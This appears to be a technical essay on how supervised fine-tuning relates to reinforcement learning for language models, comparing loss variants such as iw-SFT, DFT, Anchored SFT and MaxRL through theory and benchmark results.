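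Convergence can be slow. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a two-lever example in which one round brings a negligible gain, which can happen when the starting policy rarely pulls the best lever. If it pulls that lever once in a thousand tries, one round raises the reward from 0.5005 to 0.5010, although a reward of 1 is available. Brun and Sun's theorem guarantees a reward within 0.01 of the best after 17 rounds.

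An opening word may lead to a correct answer only 30% of the time before training, but SFT on complete correct responses also changes the tokens that follow it. If every token follows its distribution given eventual success, the whole response follows π_ref⁺, and accuracy reaches 1 in a single round. The lever problem arises instead when success depends on something outside the model's control, such as a rater whose verdicts vary or a website that responds unpredictably to an agent.

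Graded rewards cause a similar shortfall even when they aren't random. Suppose one response always earns 0.5, another always earns 1, and the reference policy writes them equally often. SFT that weights each response by its reward again earns 5/6 on average. Unlike the lever player, the curator can see which response is better. Keeping only responses with a grade of 1 raises the average reward to 1 after one round, while keeping both without weights leaves it at 0.75. However, a strict threshold discards data and removes every prompt on which the reference policy never earns the top grade.

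Limited model capacity can also make the two objectives favour different policies. Suppose the correct two-token answers are 11 and 22, the wrong ones are 12 and 21, and the filtered data contain 11 and 22 in equal numbers. If the model has to choose its second token without regard to its first, the best fit to the data chooses each token at random, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Always writing 11 would give 100%, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because it gives 22 zero probability. Language models condition on earlier tokens, so they would not fail in exactly this way. A small model could still have trouble keeping several solution methods apart, and SFT penalises it for dropping any of them. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved convergence for a procedure with the same update as Brun and Sun's, but only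 without function approximation, so the proof does not cover neural networks of limited capacity.

With a deterministic verifier, SFT can bring J to 1 on the training prompts by memorising one correct response to each, so finite data need not limit it there. It can still fall short on new prompts, even from the same source. In the theoretical model of *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), this shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of expert examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. The shortfall is largest when the compute budget for a response is close to the expected time to a solution, because successful solutions then vary the most and are hardest to imitate.

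### Held-out loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions

Comparing held-out SFT loss with accuracy shows how closely the bound tracks J, even if the bound's constant is unknown. On new prompts from the same source, the SFT loss equals KL(π_ref⁺‖π_θ) plus a term that training cannot change, so the bound falls when this loss rises. In some experiments, the bound may therefore fall while accuracy holds or improves.

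O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report such a case on four business tasks. Their data suit the test well because each training response had already passed the automated evaluation later used to score the models. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models and a smaller one on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs (passes over the data). For both 8-billion-parameter models, held-out loss on every task reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The evaluation scores held steady or rose through eight epochs.

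Held-out loss can still be useful. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, keeping the model, dataset and training method fixed, runs with lower loss generally scored better, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. This relationship did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but scored worse.

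In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a larger divergence in an experiment on long reasoning traces. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how often the model saw each example. With one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. With 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it averaged 38.5%, even though held-out loss rose substantially with repetition. Repetition helped smaller models only up to a point. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128.

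Much of the improvement came from finishing more responses before the length limit. On GPQA, the single-pass model finished only 31% of its responses, compared with 99% for the 16-pass model. Among finished responses, accuracy was about the same, at 43% and 41% respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the models may have finished easier questions more often, but it suggests how loss and accuracy can diverge. The token that ends a response is one among thousands, so it adds almost nothing to the loss, but a response without it may contain no answer to grade.

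Loss can also rise without accuracy falling in multiple-choice tests, where only the ranking of the options counts. Suppose the log-probability of the right option falls from −2 to −3 while that of its closest rival falls from −2.5 to −5. The loss on the right option rises by one nat, but its lead grows from 0.5 to 2. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) documents this pattern in pretraining. When a one-billion-parameter model was trained for 64 passes over its data, the lead of correct options kept growing after held-out loss began to rise.

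### What the inequality leaves out

When the data come from a teacher, the model usually starts far from the point where the bound is tight. Suppose the teacher's traces are 5,000 tokens long and the student differs from the teacher's distribution over successful traces by 0.1 nats per token. The divergence is 500 nats, and with c = 0.5 the bound is about −249. If SFT reduces the difference to 0.02 nats per token, the bound rises to about −49. Since J always lies between 0 and 1, accuracy could rise or fall while the bound improves this much. A higher bound guarantees a higher J only if the bound equals J at the start.

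The reward in the inequality reflects only whether the filter would keep a response, which can have little to do with the benefits of training. Kopiczko and colleagues split a teacher's reasoning traces by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each set separately. Under the theorem, SFT on the wrong traces maximises a lower bound on the probability of a wrong answer. Yet after 16 passes, the model trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. It was slightly behind on AIME 2025, at 33.3% against 34.2%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong traces helped because they came from harder problems. A trace with a wrong answer may also contain plenty of sound working, and it still shows how to finish a long solution.

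Even a perfectly tight bound would give no information about tasks outside the training distribution, because J is an average over the training prompts. O'Neill and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the score on the trained task by 0.32 to 0.66 for three of their four tasks and barely changed it for the fourth. In every case it lowered the scores on the other tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a customer-support task, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting and content instructions, also fell, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

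A theory of generalisation therefore needs assumptions about how new prompts relate to the training prompts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) makes such assumptions in a simplified model where each training question has several correct answers. It proves that both SFT and RL can reach high accuracy on questions the training data cover. Out-of-distribution prompts, where only one of those answers is still correct, need a separate analysis.

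## Replacing the log-probability in supervised fine-tuning

Several methods aim to bring SFT closer to RL by changing the loss while keeping SFT's fixed dataset. Most of them give some responses or tokens more weight than others, whereas ordinary SFT weights every training token equally.

### Importance-weighted SFT

In ordinary SFT, the bound on J is exact only where the model matches the reference policy, and training moves the model away from that point. Qin and Springenberg let the point of contact move too. They introduce an auxiliary distribution q, write the importance weight π_θ/π_ref as (q/π_ref) × (π_θ/q), and apply u ≥ 1 + log u to the second factor only:

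J(θ) ≥ E_ref[(q/π_ref) × r × (1 + log(π_θ/q))]

When q is held fixed, the only part of the bound that training can change is E_ref[(q/π_ref) × r × log π_θ]. This is SFT with a weight of q/π_ref on each correct response. The bound is exact where π_θ = q. Setting q = π_ref makes every weight 1, which gives ordinary SFT. In importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), Qin and Springenberg instead set q to a slightly out-of-date copy of the model and refresh it during training, so that the point where the bound is exact follows the model.

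In Qin and Springenberg's two-lever game, iw-SFT learns to pull the better lever every time. If the policy fits the weighted data completely before each refresh of q, the share of left pulls falls just as it does over repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and imitating, but iw-SFT needs no new samples. The information it uses comes from π_ref, although they describe it as recovered from the discarded failures. The reference policy pulls left half the time, yet left pulls make up only a third of the successes, so left pulls must fail more often.

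In their language-model experiment, they had no access to Gemini Flash's probabilities for the reasoning traces, so they needed a stand-in. They compared several 32-billion-parameter models, found that these assigned the traces similar total log-probabilities, and used the model they were about to train. The weight q/π_ref then measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. All weights start at 1, and the responses the model learns fastest end up with the largest weights.

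The objective is still a lower bound on J, up to a constant, but the same is true of SFT with any positive weights, because the inequality π ≥ q(1 + log(π/q)) holds for any positive q. With the wrong reference policy, however, the bound no longer becomes exact as q approaches the model, which removes the theoretical reason for preferring iw-SFT.

The weights also need limits, because a response's weight is a product over its tokens. If the log-probability of each token in a 5,000-token trace rises by 0.01, the weight becomes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Qin and Springenberg describe two ways to limit the weight. One clips each token's ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8 and then clips the product. The other applies the same limits to the logarithm of each token's ratio and multiplies the result by 0.1. Taken literally, the second formula gives a 5,000-token trace a weight of at least e¹⁰⁰ before training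 starts, so they probably ran something slightly different.

On AIME 2024, iw-SFT scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same 1,000 examples. AIME has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 20 and 17 correct answers. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. The gap was 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond (64.1% against 60.6%) and 0.4 points on MATH500 (94.8% against 94.4%). Qin and Springenberg copied most of the baseline scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the models. Extending the SFT model's reasoning, by inserting the word "Wait" where it would have stopped, raised its GPQA score to 63.6% and left its AIME score unchanged.

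The method followed its theory more closely on simulated robots, where Qin and Springenberg estimated the reference policy by imitating all the data before filtering. Adding iw-SFT's importance weights to training on the same quality-graded data raised the score on one walking task from 66.2 to 75.8, but changed the scores on most other tasks by no more than two points.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues took a different route. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor 1/π_θ, which they blame for SFT's weak generalisation, by multiplying the loss by the probability of the reference response y*:

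loss = −sg(π_θ(y*|x)) × log π_θ(y*|x)

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat the bracketed quantity as a constant when differentiating. The gradient of the loss is therefore

−π_θ × (∇π_θ/π_θ) = −∇π_θ

which is the gradient of −π_θ(y*|x). So DFT maximises the probability of the reference response instead of its logarithm. If the reward is 1 for an exact copy and 0 otherwise, this probability is J itself, and the method is RL on that reward with no inequality involved.

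In this form, DFT does not work. The probability of a long response is so small that the weight on its loss is almost zero. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, weighting whole responses left average accuracy at 15.75%, compared with 15.92% before training. The successful version weights each token separately:

loss = −Σ_t sg(p_t) × log p_t

where p_t is the model's probability for the t-th token, given the reference text before it. This maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas the probability of the response is their product. The sum is the number of tokens that the model would guess correctly, on average, if it saw the reference text up to each one. The derivation from RL therefore motivates a loss that fails, and the success of the token-level loss needs some other explanation.

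Wu and colleagues trained five models for one pass over 100,000 worked solutions from a dataset called NuminaMath-CoT, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 30.28 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 39.60 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 14.81 | 18.15 |
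| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.87 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 2.26 | 4.65 |

DFT beat SFT on every model. On some benchmarks, SFT made the model worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 15.88% to 12.63% on OlympiadBench after SFT, but rose to 27.08% after DFT. Poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain the gap, because DFT also scored higher at each of four learning rates.

In this comparison, iw-SFT did worse than plain SFT on LLaMA-3.2-3B. On LLaMA-3.1-8B it beat SFT on average but scored lower on one benchmark, Minerva Math (4.31% against 5.78%). Wu and colleagues report that it also scored lower on AMC 2023, but the SFT score they quote, 8.28%, is DeepSeekMath's. The correct score for LLaMA-3.1-8B is 5.16%, below iw-SFT's 7.34%. On the larger Qwen model, iw-SFT beat DFT.

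DFT's advantage over SFT shrank with better data and longer training. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three passes over verified reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, SFT reached 29.16% and DFT 38.19%, a gap of 9.0 points, down from 13.6. SFT itself improved by 11.2 points with the same loss.

### The gradient on a single token

According to Wu and colleagues, the factor 1/π_θ makes SFT unstable, because it becomes very large when the model gives a reference token a low probability. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *GFT* and call the result "gradient explosion".

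However, 1/π_θ multiplies ∇π_θ, which shrinks in proportion to π_θ. If the correct token has probability p, the derivative of p with respect to that token's logit is p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the derivative of log p, which is 1 − p and so never exceeds 1.

| Probability of the correct token | Gradient for log p | Gradient for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
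| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The gradients on all the other logits add up to the same size with the opposite sign, so SFT's gradient is bounded there too. The step from the logits to the parameters is the same for both losses. Gradients may still become large in that step, but not because of 1/π_θ.

Gan and colleagues report that training became volatile when they removed their limit on this factor. But their method also lowers the probability of poor responses. When training lowers a token's probability p, the gradient of log p approaches its maximum size as the token becomes rarer, so the updates do not weaken. SFT only raises the probability of training tokens, and in that case the gradient shrinks as the token becomes likely.

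The losses differ mainly in how they distribute the gradient across tokens. Under log p, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets about ten times the gradient of a token at 0.9, while under p it gets about a ninth of the other token's gradient. This distribution matters more than the overall size of the gradients because the Adam-type optimisers used in these experiments largely cancel any constant factor.

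Training with the probability loss therefore teaches the model little about tokens to which it gives low probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens and the same small learning rate, raising the correct token from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many steps with p as with log p, and raising it from 0.01% to 50% takes about 980 times as many. This helps if the low-probability tokens are mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording, but hurts if they are what the model needs to learn.

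### Sharpening and the sampling temperature

The two losses also have different optima. Suppose that in some context the training data continue with one token 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The model maximises average log-probability by reproducing these proportions, but it maximises average probability by always predicting the more common token. That gives an average probability of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the 60/40 mixture.

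Lowering an SFT model's sampling temperature has a similar effect without retraining. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unmodified distribution. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and at 0 the model always takes the likeliest. Wu and colleagues ran their evaluations at a temperature of 1.0, which gives a sharpened model an advantage. If a model gives 1% of its probability at each of 500 steps to tokens that would ruin the solution, it avoids all of them only 0.7% of the time. Cutting that 1% to 0.1% raises the figure to 61%, while at temperature 0 both models would avoid those tokens every time.

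So some of DFT's lead may come from sharpening rather than from better mathematics, and testing the SFT models at lower temperatures would show how much. Wu and colleagues' analysis of token probabilities is consistent with sharpening. SFT raised probabilities fairly evenly across the training text, while DFT pushed some towards 1 and others towards 0. The lowest-probability tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, where a writer often has several acceptable choices.

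### When each loss works better

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues tested a family of losses that includes both:

loss = (1 − p^α)/α

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes −log p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as token-level DFT. The gradient on the correct token's logit is p^α(1 − p), so the model learns less from low-probability tokens when α is larger. For α between 0 and 1, the optimum is the data distribution at a temperature of 1 − α.

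Li and colleagues argue that the best loss depends on how much the model already knows about the task, which they measure by its average probability for the training tokens before fine-tuning. They used mathematics as the task the models know well, medicine as the middle case, and "figfont" puzzles, in which large letters are drawn out of ordinary characters, as the unfamiliar one. These are the results for one model on each:

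| Task and model | Average token probability | Test temperature | Before training | log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 1.0 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The token gradients explain much of this pattern. In the puzzles, three of the four models started with an average token probability of about 0.01, where the probability loss has a gradient of 0.0099. Training with this loss did not enable any of the four to solve a puzzle, and it made their outputs worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for similarity to the right answer fell from 44.9 to 10.2, whereas training with log p raised it to 82.5.

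In mathematics, training on low-probability tokens seems to do harm. Li and colleagues kept the log-probability loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 17.0% to 32.0%, almost the same as the 32.8% it reached with the probability loss. So most of the improvement comes from ignoring low-probability tokens, and removing the logarithm is one way to do that.

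The comparison across tasks is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues tested mathematics at a temperature of 1.0, where sharpening helps most, and the other two tasks at 0. Some of their other experiments avoid this problem. In general instruction-following, a judge preferred the model trained on p to the one trained on log p in 41.0% of comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter model, 49.6% with 7 billion and 57.5% with 14 billion. The learning rate also fell by a factor of 50 between the smallest model and the largest, although Li and colleagues present model size as the only change. Factual recall is a cleaner case, in which the training data contain facts that the model doesn't know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

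### Anchored SFT

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a similar failure on medical questions. After DFT on 10,000 examples, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 29.19%, down from 31.38% before training. Elsewhere the paper gives 25.97% for DFT in what appears to be the same setup. DFT also moved the model much further from its starting point than SFT did.

The proposed remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

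λ × KL(π_base‖π_θ)

where π_base is the model before fine-tuning and λ is 0.05. The penalty pulls each logit towards its original value with a force of λ × (π_base − π_θ). Average accuracy rose to 42.03%. The penalty alone cannot account for this, because SFT with a KL penalty scored only 30.95%.

The combination may succeed because its two parts prevent different kinds of damage. The medical explanations in the training data are untidy; one example in the paper has "impoant" for "important". The probability loss gives little weight to such tokens, and the penalty stops the model from sharpening too far on the rest. Results with other models fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B started at 65.27% and fell to 60.02% with SFT and 45.67% with DFT. Anchored SFT finished at 65.86%, so here it mostly avoided harm and taught the model very little.

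The amount of data also matters. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT overtook SFT, scoring 38.06% to SFT's 35.71%, while Anchored SFT scored 39.98%. A loss that learns rare tokens slowly should benefit from more training. Anchored SFT's penalty requires keeping the original model in memory, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* presents a theorem that DFT has a tighter bound than SFT. The theorem treats DFT as iw-SFT with q proportional to the product of the probabilities that the reference policy and the model assign to a correct response. The proof compares only the terms that contain log π_θ and drops the others, which depend on q. Dropping them is fine when training with a fixed q, because they have no gradient. But SFT and DFT use different q's, so these terms differ between the two bounds, and a comparison of tightness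 has to include them.

Restoring them changes the result, because either bound can then be the tighter one, depending on the model's probabilities. At the start of the four-answer example, J is 0.50, SFT's full bound is 0.50 and DFT's is 0.29. Once the model gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, J is 0.90, SFT's bound is 0.79 and DFT's is 0.88.

For the token-level loss that people actually use, a simpler argument does favour DFT. Suppose there is one reference answer and the reward is for an exact copy. A product of probabilities is at least 1 minus the sum of their shortfalls, and 1 − p is never larger than −log p, so

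J ≥ 1 − Σ_t (1 − p_t) ≥ 1 + Σ_t log p_t

Token-level DFT maximises the middle expression, up to a constant, and the last expression is SFT's bound. DFT's bound is therefore always at least as tight. But if each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.99, DFT's bound is −4.00 and SFT's is −4.03. Both are uninformative, because the quantity they bound cannot be negative. The difference between them is unlikely to explain a 13-point gain in accuracy.

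### Clipping and adaptive losses

Proximal SFT, from 2025, limits how fast the model can change. Li and colleagues describe it as SFT with the clipping rule from PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The rule compares a token's current probability with its probability in a recent copy of the model, and stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes a limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before its gradient becomes zero, and it can rise further once the copy is updated. Unlike DFT, Proximal SFT does not shrink the initial gradient on a rare token.

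Gan and colleagues compared these methods in their own mathematics experiments, again with 100,000 NuminaMath examples. Averaged over their six benchmarks, the scores are:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 40.4 |

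DFT still beats SFT on all three models, but only by one to three points. Wu and colleagues found a gap of more than 13 points on both Qwen models. The averages aren't directly comparable because four of the six benchmarks are different. The untrained models also score much higher here on the benchmarks that the two papers share, which suggests that the evaluation procedure makes a large difference. Anchored SFT is the best of the four methods on one model and the worst on the other two.

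A fixed loss has to treat all rare tokens alike. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, use the same family of losses as Li and colleagues but let α vary from token to token. Their first formula is

α = (1 − √(1 − p)) / (1 + √(1 − p))

which rises from 0 to 1 as the probability of the training token rises from 0 to 1. It changes SFT very little. With α held constant during differentiation, the gradient at p = 0.01 is 0.98 instead of 0.99, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.44 instead of 0.50. No token loses more than about 11% of its gradient.

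Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that each loss in the family is lowest when the model matches the data distribution, but this holds only in the limit as α approaches 0. With the 60/40 data and α = 1, matching the data gives a loss of 0.48, which is higher than the 0.40 from always predicting the more common token.

Wang and colleagues' main method, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), makes a bigger change by setting α according to how concentrated the model's whole prediction is. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01. If the remaining 99% is spread over many tokens, α is small and the training token keeps most of its SFT gradient. If another token has nearly all of the 99%, α is larger and the gradient is much smaller. They call the second case a "confident conflict" and want to protect the model from it. They report that DEFT beats the log-probability loss in nearly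 all the domains they tested, using seven models. However, a confident conflict can occur either because the training data are wrong or because the model is wrong and the data would correct it. The concentration of the prediction doesn't distinguish between these cases.

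## Training on the model's own correct answers

A developer with a verifier can replace a fixed dataset with the model's own correct answers. This can supply responses that the original dataset lacks, which changing the loss can't do. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the developer uses SFT to train the model on the rest. The improved model then writes the next dataset.

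*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this loop, called ReST-EM, to train Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The models gained more from their own filtered solutions than from human-written ones, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

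Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, from 2023, runs the loop only once. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), from 2022, generates one solution per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step. When the model fails a problem, the developer gives it the correct answer and has it write a solution that leads to it. Singh and colleagues tried such hints in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

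### Why each round makes the bound tight again

The gap in the Jensen bound has an exact form for a single prompt. Let q be any distribution over correct responses. For a correct response, π(y|x) = p(x) × π⁺(y|x), because π⁺ is the model's own distribution rescaled to sum to 1 over the correct responses. Taking logarithms and subtracting log q gives

log(π/q) = log p + log(π⁺/q)

Averaging over q turns the last term into −KL(q‖π⁺), so

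log p(x) = E_q[log(π/q)] + KL(q‖π⁺)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on log p, and the divergence is the gap between the bound and log p. In the four-answer example, if q always picks A, the bound is −1.61 and the gap is 0.92, which add up to log 0.5, or −0.69.

Expectation-maximisation alternates between the two terms. The expectation step closes the gap by setting q = π⁺, which in practice means sampling from the current model and keeping the correct responses. The maximisation step holds q fixed and raises E_q[log π], which is SFT on those responses. As the model changes, π⁺ moves away from q and the gap reopens until the next round of sampling. If the procedure is exact, every round starts from a tight bound, so raising the bound must also raise the pass rate on the prompt, as it did for J.

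This guarantee requires the new model to fit the filtered data at least as well as the old one did. If training continues from the old model, any improvement in fit is enough. ReST-EM restarts from the original model in every round, so it must first relearn what it learned in earlier rounds. Singh and colleagues chose to restart because it gave similar scores on the trained task and much better transfer to other tasks.

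With many prompts, the guarantee applies to the average of log p, provided every prompt has equal weight. Singh and colleagues derive the bound for each prompt separately, but their training formula omits the factor 1/p(x) that makes q sum to 1, so their objective is the bound on J instead.

### The gradient of log p

The gradient of log p uses only correct responses:

∇ log p = ∇p / p

= Σ_correct ∇π / p

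= Σ_correct (π/p) × ∇ log π

= E_{π⁺}[∇ log π]

The third line uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, and the last line holds because π/p is the probability of a given correct response under π⁺. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives this proof. It also shows that if a developer samples until a set number of correct responses have arrived, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p.

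REINFORCE estimates ∇p, where p is the prompt's pass rate, and ∇p equals p × ∇ log p. On a single prompt, ∇p and ∇ log p have the same direction and differ only in length, so changing the step size can remove the difference. With several prompts, the total gradient is a sum in which each prompt's ∇ log p is weighted by p. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe REINFORCE as fitting the same correct responses as likelihood training, but in effect drawing prompts in proportion to their pass rates.

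Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove this link between SFT and REINFORCE for a binary reward. They also ran the loop for five rounds with Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains. The number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. The training solutions came from the same tasks, so memorisation may account for some of the gain, but it cannot explain how a model first solves a task that every earlier model failed. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the final model's had up to 35.

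When a task had several valid solutions, they trained only on the one with the shortest plan. This departs from their theorem because it adds a preference for short plans that the binary reward lacks. Other selection rules they tried, such as keeping several solutions per task, worked less well.

The gradient identity also requires the correct responses to come from the current model, and hints break this condition. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives a small example in which a model assigns two correct responses probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, and a hint changes these to 0.10 and 0.02. Training on the hinted samples without importance weights has the same expected gradient as ordinary RL with rewards of 10 and 0.5, although the verifier gives both responses a reward of 1. This distortion can be useful. When Kim and Barke trained Qwen3-1.7B on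 problems it rarely solved, ordinary RL collapsed towards the few problems it could already solve, while training with guided samples delayed or avoided the collapse, even without importance weights.

### Maximum Likelihood RL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls its method MaxRL and takes the average of log p as the objective. It starts from the standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

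Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail, it equals 1 − pass@k, and so

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term is the RL gradient. The later terms matter most when p is small, because pass@k then rises steeply with p.

Estimating each term separately would be laborious, but a small change to REINFORCE does the whole job. REINFORCE samples N responses, adds up the gradients of the K correct ones and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update if K is zero. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and when there is one, the average over the correct samples is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p. The expected update is therefore

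[1 − (1 − p)^N] × ∇ log p

which is exactly the sum of the first N terms of the series. Extra samples make REINFORCE's estimate of ∇p less noisy. In MaxRL they also change the objective, moving it closer to log p.

Take two prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01, and let N be 100. In this table, the weight on ∇ log p is the weight on ∇p multiplied by p:

| Method | Weight on ∇p | Weight on ∇ log p | Ratio of the ∇ log p weights, p = 0.5 to p = 0.01 |
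|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | p | 50 to 1 |
| GRPO, with many samples | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | √(p/(1 − p)) | 10 to 1 |
| MaxRL, N = 100 | [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 1.6 to 1 |
| Exact likelihood | 1/p | 1 | 1 to 1 |

With one sample per prompt, MaxRL is the same as REINFORCE and the ratio is 50 to 1. With 16 samples, the ratio is about 7 to 1. GRPO's weight on ∇p rises again for easy prompts, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99 gets the same weight as one with 0.01. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this rise contributes to the loss of diversity under GRPO.

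The paper's cleanest test is image classification, where the exact likelihood gradient is available. On ImageNet, a classifier trained with MaxRL closely matched ordinary cross-entropy training when given enough samples, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate. The next test used a small transformer and a million computer-generated mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze outperformed RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, with 128 samples, and MaxRL with 16 samples outperformed GRPO with 128.

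When data were scarce, MaxRL was slower at first. In the paper's experiment with a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving until training ended at 50.

The paper's largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO-trained and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. The MaxRL models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k as GRPO, which is the source of the reported "up to 20×" efficiency gain. That gain applies to sampling after training, and only helps a user who has a perfect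 verifier to pick out the correct response.

### Which objective approximates which

Qin and Springenberg treat expected reward as the goal and the logarithmic objective as a bound on it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead treats log p as the goal and expected reward as a first-order approximation to it. Both views rest on the inequality p ≥ 1 + log p. The first term of the expansion of log p in powers of 1 − p is p − 1, which lies above log p, and each further term brings the sum down towards log p. At p = 0.01, the sum is −0.99 after one term and −4.39 after 100, while log p is −4.61.

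The inequality does not determine which side should be the goal. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any increasing function of p to p itself. On a single prompt, every such function ranks policies the same way, and a sufficiently flexible model maximises all of them by always solving every prompt. Davis and Recht compare the choice to picking between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. The objective can still affect a model that does not reach a perfect score, because it determines which prompts the model learns during a limited training run.

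How users will judge the model also matters. The derivative of pass@16 with respect to the pass rate p is about 14 at p = 0.01 and almost zero at p = 0.5, so training for pass@16 should concentrate on hard prompts. MaxRL's gains in pass@k are expected given its objective, but its gains in pass@1 are more surprising. Song and colleagues, some of whom also developed MaxRL, did not reproduce the pass@1 gains in a different setting, where they mixed RL on mathematics with a little ordinary text. There, REINFORCE gave higher accuracy and MaxRL gave higher pass@16.

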